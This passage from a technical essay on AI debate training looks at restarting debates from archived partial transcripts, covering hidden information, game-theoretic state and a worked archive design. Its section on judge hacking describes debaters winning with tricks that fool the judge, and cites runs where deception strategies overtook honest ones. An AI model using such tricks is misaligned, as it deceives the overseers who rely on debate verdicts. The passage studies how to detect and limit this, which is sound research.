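Carro and colleagues tested somewhat longer debates, in which each side spoke three times about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward. Carro and colleagues didn't compare these debates with shorter ones, so the gain may not come from the additional turns. Results for AI judges were mixed, which is a concern because automated training relies on AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

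### How much a restart could save

Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, as Irving and colleagues note, and the routes in Montezuma's Revenge take hundreds of actions. DeepMind's debates, by contrast, end after two or three plies. Every two-ply debate reaches Bob's critique, so he doesn't have to remember a long route to get there. Restarting at that point saves only the computation needed to write one solution.

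An archive for such short debates could still keep solutions that Bob failed to refute. It would be more like a list of difficult exercises than Go-Explore's map of routes. It might be useful, especially for questions like the five on which stronger critics found counterexamples, but Bob would still have to do the hard part of the search within his critique.

That search can take many steps. To build a counterexample, a critic must choose an input, trace the program on it, work out the right answer and compare the two. If the critic chooses a good input but then makes an arithmetic mistake, the whole attempt fails. Storing the critique just before the mistake would let the critic continue from there. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the critics had no hidden reasoning, so these steps appeared in the critique itself, and the judge also saw their false starts. DeepMind's critics work through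 the steps in private before writing at most 150 visible words, so the transcript would not contain any point partway through the search.

Restarts between plies would save more in longer debates. Suppose a refutation takes five good turns from Bob, and he gets each one right 30% of the time. Under prefix-then-diverge, a fresh debate reaches the fifth turn with the first four correct about 0.8% of the time. If the debate has ten plies, the program selects that turn in only a tenth of cases, so Bob would practise the final step in fewer than one training debate in a thousand. With an archived transcript in which the first four turns are correct, training could start at the fifth.

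Longer debates would take more computation and give both sides more opportunities to mislead the judge. Even a third ply brought no benefit with a capable judge and problems like DeepMind's. The best reason to try them is the result with the weakened judge, which is closer to the intended use of debate, where the judge can't work out the answer alone.

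## Whether a partial debate transcript is a complete enough state to restart from

Restarts would save more in longer debates, but longer debates are also more likely to depend on information that isn't in the transcript. By the fifth turn, a debater may have privately worked out a plan or read a document that the opponent hasn't seen. If the training program restores only the transcript, that information is lost, and the restarted debate may not be a true continuation of the original.

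### What a restart has to restore

A usable state has two properties: the program can restore it exactly, and it contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose the archive saves x and discards z, and let y be any continuation of the debate, including the verdict. The saved part is complete if

P(y | x, z) = P(y | x)

for a given pair of debaters and a given judge. In other words, someone who knew the discarded part couldn't predict the rest of the debate any better. The archive doesn't have to save the models' random choices of words, since the point of a restart is to sample new ones.

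Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games in which nothing is hidden. In such games, every complete position has a single value under optimal play, and there is always an optimal strategy that depends only on the position and not on how the players reached it (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*).

In a debate, the "position" includes more than the arguments so far.

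| What the archive saves | Why the continuation depends on it |
|---|---|
| Question and each side's answer | The same point can support one answer and undermine another |
| Visible text, with speakers and order | Both debaters and the judge respond to it |
| Role prompts | A debater who may concede can reply differently from one who may not |
| Next speaker and turns remaining | A debater on the last turn has to answer everything now |
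| Remaining word budget | A 120-word refutation doesn't fit into 50 words |
| Judge's version, prompt and number of votes | A different judge may give a different verdict |
| Source texts and tool results | The debaters need the same evidence as before |

Some of the state needed to restart a debate is easy to overlook. Carro and colleagues told debaters which statement to defend, how many rounds there would be and how many words they could use, and forbade them to concede. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the advice on how to think changes in the second round, when the prompt tells debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument. A program that restored the text but lost track of the round would give the wrong advice. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge decides when the debate ends, so there is no fixed number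 of remaining turns to save.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debater receives a version of the transcript that puts that debater's arguments first. An archive should therefore store one neutral copy from which each side's version can be rebuilt.

The judge's version matters whenever training updates the judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a judge alongside the debaters, all based on Claude 2. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A debate saved as a win at the start of such a run might be a loss under the later judge.

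### The advantages of text

Transcripts are small. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, or about six kilobytes, so a million such debates would fit into roughly six gigabytes. Transcripts can also be restored exactly, as the single-model methods for mathematics and code already show. Because both debaters and the judge read the same text, the program can restore all three to the same point from one document.

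Human judges are an exception because a person who has judged one ending of a debate can't forget it before judging another. Ideally, each new continuation would have a new judge.

Restarting is harder for an agent that acts in a software environment. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and its transcript records that it installed a package, edited three files and started a server. Pasting that transcript into a new session doesn't repeat those changes, so the agent would work with files that don't match its record. To restart the agent properly, a program also has to save and restore the disk and the running processes, or repeat every command. Neither approach can undo changes on someone else's server or bring back the earlier version of a web page that has since changed.

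When debaters use tools, a partial transcript may not be enough to restart from, depending on the tool. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a program that compares each quotation with the source story and marks exact matches as verified. The story never changes, so the program can resume from a transcript that contains those marks. A live web search might return new results after a restart, so the archive would have to keep the old ones. Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters no tools.

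### Hidden reasoning

Many debaters write private thoughts before they speak, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees them. If the program deletes these thoughts after each turn, a restart loses nothing, because the thoughts affected the debate only through the words they led to, which are in the archive.

If a debater keeps private thoughts from one turn to the next, the transcript is an incomplete state. Suppose Bob expects the passport objection and privately decides to talk about beaches first, hoping that Alice will rest her whole case on the passport before he mentions the expedited service. The transcript includes what he says about beaches but not his plan. If the archive saved this prefix because Bob went on to win, a restarted Bob without the plan might usually lose. He could perhaps work it out again from the text, since he is the same model. But if the plan depended on a long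 private calculation, he would have to repeat it and might get it wrong.

The archive could also store the debaters' private thoughts. It would then need a separate record for each debater and would have to hide Bob's from Alice and the judge. Another option is to delete private thoughts throughout training, even in debates that start from the beginning. Debaters would then face the same conditions in restarted debates as in full ones, but they would have to redo some of their thinking on every turn.

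Most published set-ups seem to delete a debater's private reasoning between turns. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the rebuttal prompt for Alice, one of the debaters, includes the question, the transcript and the word limit, but not her earlier thoughts. Khan and colleagues give each debater a private scratchpad, but the prompt at the start of a round contains the rules, the debater's assigned answer and the current transcript. Arnesen and colleagues' second-turn prompt also starts afresh, repeating the rules and assigned positions before quoting the opponent's speech. A program could build any of these prompts from an archived transcript and a few settings.

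### Private information

Hiding a text from the judge makes a debate only slightly harder to restart. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, both debaters can read the story but the judge can't. Neither debater has an advantage over the other, and the judge is a fixed model that responds to the transcript and doesn't plan moves of its own, so the archive only has to store the story with the transcript.

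Restarting from a partial transcript is more of a problem when one debater can read something that the other can't. Suppose only Alice has seen a letter from the passport office. She tells Bob that the passport won't arrive in time, but doesn't quote the letter. If she always quotes letters that support her, she is probably bluffing, but if she never quotes letters, Bob can't infer anything from the omission. The transcript is the same in both cases, so Bob's best reply depends on what Alice does in debates where the letter is different.

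#### A game with one hidden card

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss, but a face-down card works just as well. The card is equally likely to be red or black, and only Alice sees it. She can sell it, which earns her 50 cents if it is red and costs her 50 cents if it is black. Or she can play it, and Bob then guesses the colour. Alice loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong.

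Bob's best strategy is to guess red 25% of the time and black 75% of the time. On average, playing a red card then earns Alice 50 cents and playing a black one costs her 50 cents, the same as she would get by selling.

If the selling prices are swapped, so that selling a black card earns 50 cents and selling a red card loses 50, Bob should now guess red 75% of the time. Yet the part of the game that he plays hasn't changed. He still knows only that Alice chose to play, and the payoffs for right and wrong guesses are the same as before. Only the amount Alice would have received for selling has changed, and she has already turned that option down.

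#### Subgame solving

This problem arises whenever a poker program revises its strategy partway through a hand. The program starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then computes a better one for the situation it has reached. This technique, subgame solving, was a key component of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

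The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose Alice's blueprint is to play 75% of red cards and 50% of black ones. When she plays, the card is red 60% of the time, so Bob concludes that he should always guess red. But Alice can then sell every red card and play every black one, earning 75 cents on average. Bob's blueprint was to guess red half the time, guess black a quarter of the time and otherwise give up, which also costs him a dollar. Alice could have earned only 50 cents on average against that blueprint, so recalculating mid-game made Bob easier to beat.

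Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, trace the failure to the assumption that the opponent's past strategy was fixed. If Alice had followed a different strategy, Bob would see the same game, but the reply he calculated could do much worse.

Safe methods let Alice choose, when the calculation starts, between entering the position and taking the amount she could have earned there against Bob's blueprint. This guarantees that Bob's new strategy is no easier to exploit than his old one, but the new one may be no better. In the card game, one valid solution leaves his blueprint unchanged, even though he should never give up. Kubíček and colleagues found that solutions with the same guarantee can perform very differently in the full game, and that choosing among them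 more carefully can cut exploitability by more than half.

#### Reusing a debate with a hidden document

Debate training could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the archive stores the passport debate with Alice's actual letter, which doesn't support her, and training restarts the debate from there hundreds of times. Bob wins whenever he accuses her of bluffing, so he learns to accuse her. In effect, he has learned from the reward what is in a letter he isn't supposed to see. In new debates, he may make the same accusation when Alice's letter does support her.

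The program could avoid this by changing the letter between restarts, but it would have to use each letter in the right proportion. Letters that would often lead Alice to write those same words should come up more often than letters that rarely would. Game researchers call the equivalent starting point a public belief state. It consists of the public record plus a probability for each private situation the players might be in. In Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues' example, each player holds one of 52 cards, so the state includes 104 probabilities. Without these, the public record doesn't have a well-defined value. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) likewise defines value from the public state and a probability distribution over each player's private states. The program can't list every letter Alice might have received the way it could list 52 cards.

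A restart also can't rely on working out the hidden part of the debate's state from the public text. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock et al., 2023) shows that finding even one hidden history that fits the public record is intractable in general, unless P = NP. In the paper's example, a player secretly sets a row of variables to true or false, and the game then announces random conditions that those settings satisfy. Finding settings that fit all the announcements requires solving satisfiability, a standard hard problem. Poker avoids this difficulty because it has few enough possible hands to list.

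An archive should therefore save private documents along with the debate. Saving both is enough to resume the original debate exactly, though it doesn't show how much the position is worth or how Bob should play when he doesn't know what the documents contain.

#### Simultaneous turns

Information is also hidden briefly when both sides write at once. In Khan and colleagues' debates, each debater writes an argument without seeing the other's, and then both arguments are added to the transcript. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* notes that concurrent turns make debate a game of imperfect information, while sequential turns would not. Between rounds, everything the debaters have said is public, so a program can restart from the transcript. In the middle of a round, it would have to hide one debater's new argument from the other until the other had written one too.

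A half-finished round doesn't have a fixed value either. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice is worth zero on average, so a program that had only these values couldn't recover the right proportions. Similarly, the value of Alice's opening in a simultaneous debate depends partly on how often she uses it, because Bob can prepare for openings he expects.

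When the search reaches its depth limit, the method in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, instead of assigning the position a single value. For debate, this suggests testing an archived position against several different opponents rather than relying on one estimated win rate.

### Prefixes written by older models

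So far, the same debaters have started and finished each debate, but different debaters will often finish a debate restarted from an archive. Kenton and colleagues avoid this mismatch by having the current model write each prefix just before it is needed. An archived prefix could come from a model thousands of updates behind the current one.

The current debaters can still read and continue an old transcript, so its age doesn't prevent a restart. But any win rate stored with it was measured with the debaters and judge of that time. Kenton and colleagues' debaters improved mostly early in training, so stored win rates would need fairly frequent updates at that stage. Each update takes more than a handful of new continuations. If Bob's true win rate is 50% and each continuation is a clear win or loss, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

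The text may also become less plausible as something the debaters would write. A program can measure this with the ratio

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is a stored token, sₜ is the text before it, and π_new and π_old are the current and old models. The ratio falls quickly over long texts. If the current model is 5% less likely to choose each of 100 tokens, w is about 0.006.

Whether to discard a prefix with a low ratio depends on whose words have become unlikely. If Bob now rarely proposes Bali, the archive is serving its purpose by taking him back to that opening. If Alice no longer raises the passport objection, Bob is practising against an argument he won't meet. The program should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each side. It could still keep some of Alice's abandoned arguments in case she returns to them.

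Hidden information is another source of error. Bob should interpret Alice's silence about the letter according to her current habits, so the correct probabilities change as she learns, even though the transcript stays the same.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Restarting one form of debate requires the original model as well as the transcript. In 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people about physics problems and found that dishonest debaters often benefited from ambiguity. They could wait to see which claim their opponent attacked, then choose whichever meaning suited them.

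The team illustrated the trick with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If Bob challenges her first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks reasonable, but she has counted 5 twice.

To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later turns, so it can't fit its answer to them. Bob asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the two ranges overlap and Alice can't simply add her counts. If it says no, her second range contains only one prime. If several copies disagree, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. In the theoretical version of debate, cross-examination expands the class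 of problems that optimal play can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which researchers believe is larger.

Within a single debate, a program can create a copy of Alice from an earlier point by cutting off the transcript there and giving it to the same model. If debaters keep private thoughts, the copy also needs Alice's thoughts up to that point. After a restart from an archive, the current model may not be the one that wrote Alice's opening. It can read her words and answer Bob's question, but its answer reflects what it would mean by those words. If the old model included the endpoints of a range and the current one leaves them out, Bob could expose a contradiction even though neither model contradicted itself. Training would then penalise the current model for the old model's wording.

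The theory also relies on the two debaters being copies of each other, so that an honest debater can predict how its opponent's copy will answer. The current Bob would be less able to predict an old Alice.

Storing the old model takes far more space than storing text. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes. One saved model could serve every prefix written at the same stage of training, so the storage needed may still be manageable. Otherwise, the program could ask the old model some likely questions before deleting it and store the answers, but these wouldn't cover unanticipated questions. Or it could have the current Alice define the important terms at the restart and question only copies of her from that point onward.

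### When the transcript is enough

The visible text and the settings listed earlier are enough for a restart under five conditions:

- The debaters take turns, or the program cuts the debate between simultaneous rounds.
- Both debaters can see the same source material.
- Private thoughts don't carry over from one turn to the next.
- Tools have no lasting effects beyond the results in the text.
- Nobody can question an earlier copy of a debater.

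An old transcript can meet all of these, but the program would still need current debaters and the current judge to estimate its value.

Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates appear to meet the conditions after every turn, and Khan and colleagues' debates appear to meet them between rounds. The debates in the Anthropic update have no useful restart point partway through. Each has a single round in which neither debater sees the other's argument, so the beginning is the only complete state that leaves the debaters anything to do.

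## A worked design for an archive of debate transcripts

No published system appears to train debaters by restarting them from an archive of transcripts. The closest system is probably DebateQD, from *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025). It stores short instructions on how to argue, sorted into seven categories such as rationality, authority and deception. In each generation, debaters use the instructions in full debates, the system discards the worse half of nearly every category, and a model writes variants of the rest. Taken together, the instructions generated this way were on average about 24% further apart in meaning than ones a model wrote without competition. But DebateQD starts every debate from the beginning and never changes the debater's weights.

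An archive of transcripts would instead store particular unfinished arguments, and models would train on new endings to them. The following design is untested, though researchers have tried its parts separately in board games, mathematics and text games.

### The procedure

Suppose each debate has four plies: Alice's solution, Bob's critique, Alice's defence and Bob's follow-up. A judge then votes. The visible text and settings are enough to resume the debate after any ply.

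```
archive: cell -> up to 3 prefixes, each with its settings,
         number of restarts, results and regret

for each training problem:
    with probability 0.5, if the archive has prefixes for it:
        choose a cell by priority, then one of its prefixes
    otherwise:
        write a new debate up to a random ply

    sample 8 versions of the next turn
    finish each debate with the current model and judge it
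    update the model on the 8 sampled turns only

    for each prefix in the finished debates:
        cell = (solution, claim attacked, objection type,
                next speaker)
        store the prefix if its cell is new or has room

every 1,000 steps, for each stored prefix:
    resume it several times with the current debaters
    show the results to other judges
    remove it if they reject the arguments that won
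    remove it if the next speaker usually wins from it
        and ordinary debates now often reach its cell
```

Tree searches such as AlphaZero's also branch from intermediate positions, but they expand one game at a time and can discard the tree afterwards. The archive keeps prefixes from many debates throughout training.

The pseudocode stores prefixes from both ordinary and restarted debates, so the archive could fill with variations on the prefixes that are restarted most often. Trudeau and Bowling avoided this in two versions of Go-Exploit by filling the archive only from complete games that a separate process played from the initial position. But a debate archive filled this way would almost never include a refutation that needs several rare turns in a row, because ordinary debates would so rarely get that far.

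### Grouping arguments into cells

Suppose Alice's solution reaches the equation x(x − 2) = 3(x − 2). In step 7, she divides both sides by x − 2 and concludes that x = 3 is the only solution. Bob objects that she hasn't justified the division, and Alice replies that it is routine algebra. Bob could now win by pointing out that she lost the solution x = 2, which makes both sides zero, but he usually just repeats that the step needs justification.

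The program could label this prefix "this solution, step 7, unjustified step, Bob speaks next". Other types of objection might be a calculation error, a missing case or a misreading of the question. A critique that makes the same objection to step 7 in different words would get the same label and go in the same cell. The labels have to come from a model, which may sometimes call the same objection an unjustified step and sometimes a missing case, and this would split one argument between two cells.

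Text embeddings, which represent a passage as a list of numbers, need no fixed set of labels. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a system that keeps a tree of the claims in a debate. It finds the closest match for a new claim by computing its cosine similarity to every claim in the tree, and it also counts visits. But "x = 2 is a solution" and "x = 2 is not a solution" are worded so similarly that their embeddings are likely to be similar too, though only one refutes Alice. A loose similarity threshold would merge them, and a strict one would give every rewording its own cell.

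Labels seem the better choice for mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps. Embeddings could then merge near-duplicates within each step. DebateQD's categories would be too broad on their own, since a sound objection to step 7 and a mistaken one to step 3 might both fall under "rationality".

The program also needs a rule for what to keep when a cell is full. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses a standard algorithm called MAP-Elites to evolve training problems for language models. Each cell holds one problem, and a new problem replaces it only if it scores higher. In debate, the obvious score is the win rate, but keeping only the critique that wins most often could discard one with a better unexplored follow-up. Keeping a few prefixes per cell reduces this risk.

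### Finding the refutation at step 7

Suppose Bob attacks step 7 in 2% of debates about this solution and finds the decisive follow-up in 5% of those. The full refutation appears in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of debates, or one in 1,000. If the program stores the exchange when it first occurs, it needs about 50 debates to reach the attack and 20 continuations to find the follow-up, for a total of about 70 attempts.

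However, this assumes that the program knows which prefix to resume. If it chooses uniformly among M stored prefixes, only one continuation in M starts from the right place, and the expected cost becomes

50 + 20M.

With 10 prefixes, the cost is 250 attempts. It reaches 1,000 near M = 48, where the archive no longer saves anything.

That limit is easy to reach. A program that stored one prefix from every debate would hold about 50 by the time Bob first attacked step 7. If those 50 critiques fell into 12 cells and the program chose uniformly among cells, the cost would be 290. The design therefore needs to group similar arguments, at least when selection is uniform.

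The calculation makes several simplifications:

- It counts a full debate and a continuation as equally expensive. A full debate has four turns and this continuation has one, so counting turns moves the break-even point to M = 190. If judging is the main cost, 48 is closer, because every attempt needs a verdict.
- It treats M as fixed and the other prefixes as worthless. In practice, the archive grows, and the other prefixes may teach the debaters something.
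- It assumes that Alice keeps writing the same false solution and that the judge always accepts the decisive follow-up.
- It keeps the probabilities constant. In ordinary training, attacks on step 7 would mostly lose and become rarer. If their share fell to 0.5%, the full refutation would appear once in 4,000 debates, while the stored copy would remain available.
- It treats all attacks on step 7 as equally useful.

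The last simplification hides a serious risk. Suppose three-quarters of these attacks are so badly worded that they can never lead to a decisive follow-up, and the rest lead to one 20% of the time. The average is still 5%, but a program that keeps only the first attack in each cell will store an unusable one three times out of four. Storing three attacks per cell raises the chance of having at least one usable attack from 25% to 58%.

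The program also can't identify dead ends quickly. If each continuation of a prefix has a 5% chance of success, 20 continuations will all fail 36% of the time. Sixty will all fail only about 5% of the time, so the program could reasonably give up after 60 failures.

### Carrying the refutation back to the opening

Finding the refutation isn't enough. The program updates only the continuation, so Bob's first critique still attacks step 7 just 2% of the time. But the attack is now worth more. Suppose practice raises the success rate of his follow-up from 5% to 80%. Ordinary training can then reinforce the attack, provided that Bob samples it. The chance that a group of eight critiques contains at least one attack on step 7 is

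1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%.

Before the practice, only 0.8% of groups contained a winning attack, and now 12% do. If the other seven critiques in a group lose, the average reward is 0.125, so the winning attack scores 0.875 above average and gets a strong positive update. Each success makes the next one more likely. If 4% of critiques made the attack, it would appear in 28% of groups.

On these figures, Bob needs about seven groups to sample the attack once. The main delay may be waiting for Alice to repeat the mistake, since she writes a new solution in every ordinary debate. The archive should therefore store her flawed solution as a separate prefix, with Bob speaking next.

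The removal rule also requires ordinary debates to reach the cell often. If the program removed the step-7 exchange as soon as Bob started winning from it, he would practise the follow-up in only 2% of debates and might forget it before he learned to make the attack.

There are several ways to speed this up.

#### Moving the starting point backward

Once Bob had mastered the follow-up, the backward algorithm would move the restart from Alice's defence back to her solution. This is a large step, because Bob then has to choose the whole critique himself. The program could break it into smaller steps by supplying the first few words of his critique, such as "The division in step 7", and gradually supplying fewer.

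Working backward has some theoretical support. Setlur and colleagues construct a worst case in which the number of samples ordinary training needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Training from prefixes needs only polynomially many, because the model learns the final actions first. In practice, working backward is harder with debaters that reason in private, such as those used by Kenton and colleagues. Bob may have chosen his target before he writes anything visible, so the program would also have to supply matching private reasoning.

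A good selection rule might produce a similar order without a fixed schedule. In 9x9 Go, Tsai and colleagues' buffer at first favoured positions 20 to 39 moves into the game, then shifted towards earlier ones as the program improved.

#### Relying on shared parameters

Practising the follow-up may directly change Bob's opening, through the back-generalisation that Setlur and colleagues found in mathematics. In a further experiment, they trained a model on one hard problem while showing it another problem and its solution. When the same strategy solved both, the model's success rate within four attempts reached 63% on the training problem and 60% on the other, which it had never trained on. Ordinary training on the first problem alone raised the success rate on that problem to only 18%. Showing the model an unrelated problem did not produce the same benefit.

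This is encouraging for step 7, because the attack and the follow-up concern the same mistake. If Bob learns to try x = 2, he may also become more likely to notice the division. But the experiment used only three problems, and none of them involved an opponent.

#### Training on the stored attack

The most direct method is to train Bob to imitate the critique that led to the win, but this could make his critiques less varied. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model to imitate stored solutions before reinforcement learning, its entropy eventually fell as low as 0.01, meaning its outputs had almost no variety. The share of problems it solved within 64 attempts began to fall after about 100 training steps.

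The program could also credit the stored attack with the average result of its continuations, perhaps using Arnesen and colleagues' preference formula. If the attack on step 7 wins 80% of its continuations and another critique wins 20%, the target preference for the attack is σ(7 × 0.6) = 98.5%. Bob wouldn't have to sample the attack again, but the program would still update him on old text. In Setlur and colleagues' tests, adding old solutions directly to reinforcement learning made the updates noisier and caused sudden spikes in their size, even with a correction for the difference between models. A preference method might behave differently.

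Restarting from Alice's solution is the better first choice. The current model then generates every word it is trained on, and with these numbers the restart takes only a few groups. Training on the stored attack makes more sense if Bob would now almost never sample it.

### Choosing a prefix to resume

Go-Explore selects promising states, but the two sides in a debate have opposite interests. A prefix from which Bob wins 90% of debates is promising for Bob but bad for Alice. For exploration, the side that matters is the one that speaks next, because that debater chooses the new reply. A prefix is useful if the next speaker has a much better reply available than the one they usually give.

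The archive can't measure this directly. The table shows four invented prefixes from debates about Alice's solution, and Bob speaks next in each. The visit weight is Go-Explore's 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of restarts. Regret is the average squared gap between the result and the value model's estimate at the prefix. For the first three prefixes, the estimates of Bob's chances are 5%, 50% and 90%.

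| Bob's earlier objection | Restarts | Bob's wins | Visit weight | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified division in step 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| Skipped line in step 3 | 40 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Ambiguous wording of the question | 60 | 54 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Unusual objection to step 9 | 0 | – | 1.00 | unknown |

A rule that picks Bob's highest win rate would choose the complaint about ambiguity, where he has little left to learn. A rule that picks the win rate closest to 50% would choose step 3. This suits both sides, because a 50% chance for Bob is also a 50% chance for Alice. But neither rule would choose step 7, where the missing refutation is.

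Sampling by regret wouldn't favor the step-7 prefix either, because the value model correctly predicts that Bob will lose. With Tsai and colleagues' strong preference for high regret, the prefix would almost never be sampled, and it probably wouldn't have entered the buffer. If Bob wins on the seventh restart, though, the moving average raises the prefix's regret to about 0.45, and it is sampled nearly 400 times as often as the step-3 prefix. Sampling by regret therefore helps Bob return to a refutation he has already found, but does little to help him find it.

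Favouring prefixes with few visits allows step 7 to be chosen before the first success. Here it would be chosen 23% of the time, slightly less than under uniform choice. As the visit counts even out, so do the weights, and the work required stays close to 50 + 20M. This rule keeps prefixes from being neglected, but the size of the archive is still limited.

Novelty can help with the earlier stage, when Bob hasn't yet attacked step 7. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues greatly improved their results by considering whether the agent had visited neighbouring cells, though this made little difference in Pitfall. The steps of a solution can be used in a similar way. If the archive has no attack on step 7, the program could ask Bob for one. Asking him to attack each of 12 steps in turn would reach step 7 within 12 debates instead of about 50. Novelty is harder to use outside mathematics,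 because the most unusual objection may be irrelevant.

The judge's votes could also reveal a near miss. Suppose each of the judge's eight votes has a 5% chance of going to Bob when Bob has no good follow-up. If the votes are independent, Bob gets at least one 34% of the time, but three or more only 0.6% of the time. A follow-up that wins three votes is therefore worth exploring even though it loses the debate. A reasonable rule might divide restarts among rarely visited prefixes, near misses and cases of high regret.

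#### Regret for one stored debate

Suppose Bob finally makes the decisive follow-up and wins all eight votes, so his result is z = 1. The table gives the value model's estimate of his reward after each ply and two versions of the regret. The published version, from Tsai and colleagues, divides by one less than the number of terms, while the other is an ordinary average.

| Prefix ends after | Estimate for Bob | Squared gap | Published regret | Ordinary average |
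|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's solution | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Bob's attack | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Alice's defence | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Bob's follow-up | 0.70 | 0.09 | undefined | 0.09 |

After Alice's defence, for example, the published regret is (0.95² + 0.30²)/1 = 0.99. The different divisor hardly matters over dozens of Go moves, but in a four-ply debate it reverses the order of the first three prefixes. Bob would restart just before the follow-up under the published formula, but just after Alice's solution under the ordinary average. He needs to practise at both points, starting with the one later in the debate.

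Regret also doesn't identify who made the mistake. From Alice's side, the estimates are 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.30 and the result is 0, so the squared gaps are the same as from Bob's side. The jump in Bob's estimates from 0.05 to 0.70 is more informative, since it shows that his last turn changed the debate.

### How judge hacking fills the archive

None of these numbers can be used to tell a sound refutation from a trick that fools the judge. Suppose Bob writes 1,000 critiques, of which 10 have sound refutations and 30 have tricks. These 40 win 80% of the time, and the other 960 win 10% of the time. The archive stores every winner, then keeps only those that win three more times after a restart. The table shows the expected number left after each check. The last two checks use judges whose weaknesses differ from the training judge's. They accept 80% of the sound refutations but only 20% of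 the tricks.

| Stage | Sound | Tricks | Other | Share that are tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All critiques | 10 | 30 | 960 | 3% |
| Won once | 8 | 24 | 96 | 19% |
| Won three more times | 4.1 | 12.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Second judge agreed | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 43% |
| Third judge agreed | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 16% |

Repeating the test with the same judge removes lucky wins but not tricks, so a stricter test leaves a larger share of tricks in the archive. Each restart from a trick gives Bob more practice at using it.

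DebateQD gives a small example of selecting for wins. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, instructions based on rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion shouldn't be the only objective. In another run, however, strategies that won more often also led to more accurate judging, with a correlation of 0.892. Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept one category of strategies weak, which probably inflated that figure.

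Other judges help only if they make different mistakes. If the second judge in the table also accepted 80% of the tricks, tricks would still make up 75% of the archive. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. They also note that researchers have done little to test debates with several judges.

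Rechecking has other limits. A sound refutation may be too difficult for the additional judges to follow, and the program would then discard the kind of argument it was meant to find. The additional judges also affect only which prefixes stay in the archive, so if the original judge still supplies the reward, Bob can learn the trick again from any starting point. Adding the additional judges to the reward would address this, but Bob would then learn to exploit them too, so at least one judge should stay out of training.

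Even occasional wrong verdicts could matter. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that noisy feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy in learning through debate. An archive might make this worse by repeatedly returning to a debate whose verdict was wrong, since a wrong verdict often looks like high regret.

Problems with known answers are a better check than another judge's opinion. The program could compare how often each type of objection wins against correct and incorrect solutions. If complaints about ambiguity win 90% of the time against both, they are probably a trick. The cells already record the type of objection, which makes this comparison easy. This check would still miss tricks that work only on problems too hard to have known answers.

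The program could keep a trick it finds and resume the debate with Alice to speak next, so that she can look for a reply that exposes the trick. This would use the archive to repair a weakness in the debate, but only if the judge would change its verdict in response.

### Effects on ordinary debates

Under ideal conditions, restarts don't change what counts as the best way to play from the beginning. Limits on turns and words make debate a finite game. Suppose also that both debaters see all the relevant information and the judge follows a fixed rule. Every prefix s then has a value V*(s), the expected reward that Bob can guarantee from there against any opponent. Let V^π(s) be the amount that his policy π guarantees. Training with restart distribution ρ tries to maximise

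Σₛ ρ(s) V^π(s).

A policy that plays optimally from every prefix maximises every term at once, whatever the restart distribution. Any policy that achieves this maximum must play optimally from each prefix with positive probability. So as long as some debates start from the beginning, a policy that is optimal for the archive is also optimal for ordinary debates. This holds even if the stored prefixes contain mistakes, because learning how to continue after a mistake doesn't force a debater to make it.

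The argument requires exact learning, in which the debater can choose the best reply to each prefix separately and practises enough to find it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prefixes, so improving its reply to one prefix can worsen its replies to others.

For example, suppose Bob's network can't distinguish restarted debates from ordinary ones and asks for more detail with the same probability x in both. He wins 0.6 − 0.2x of ordinary debates and 0.2 + 0.4x of restarted ones. If a share λ of debates are restarts, his average win rate is

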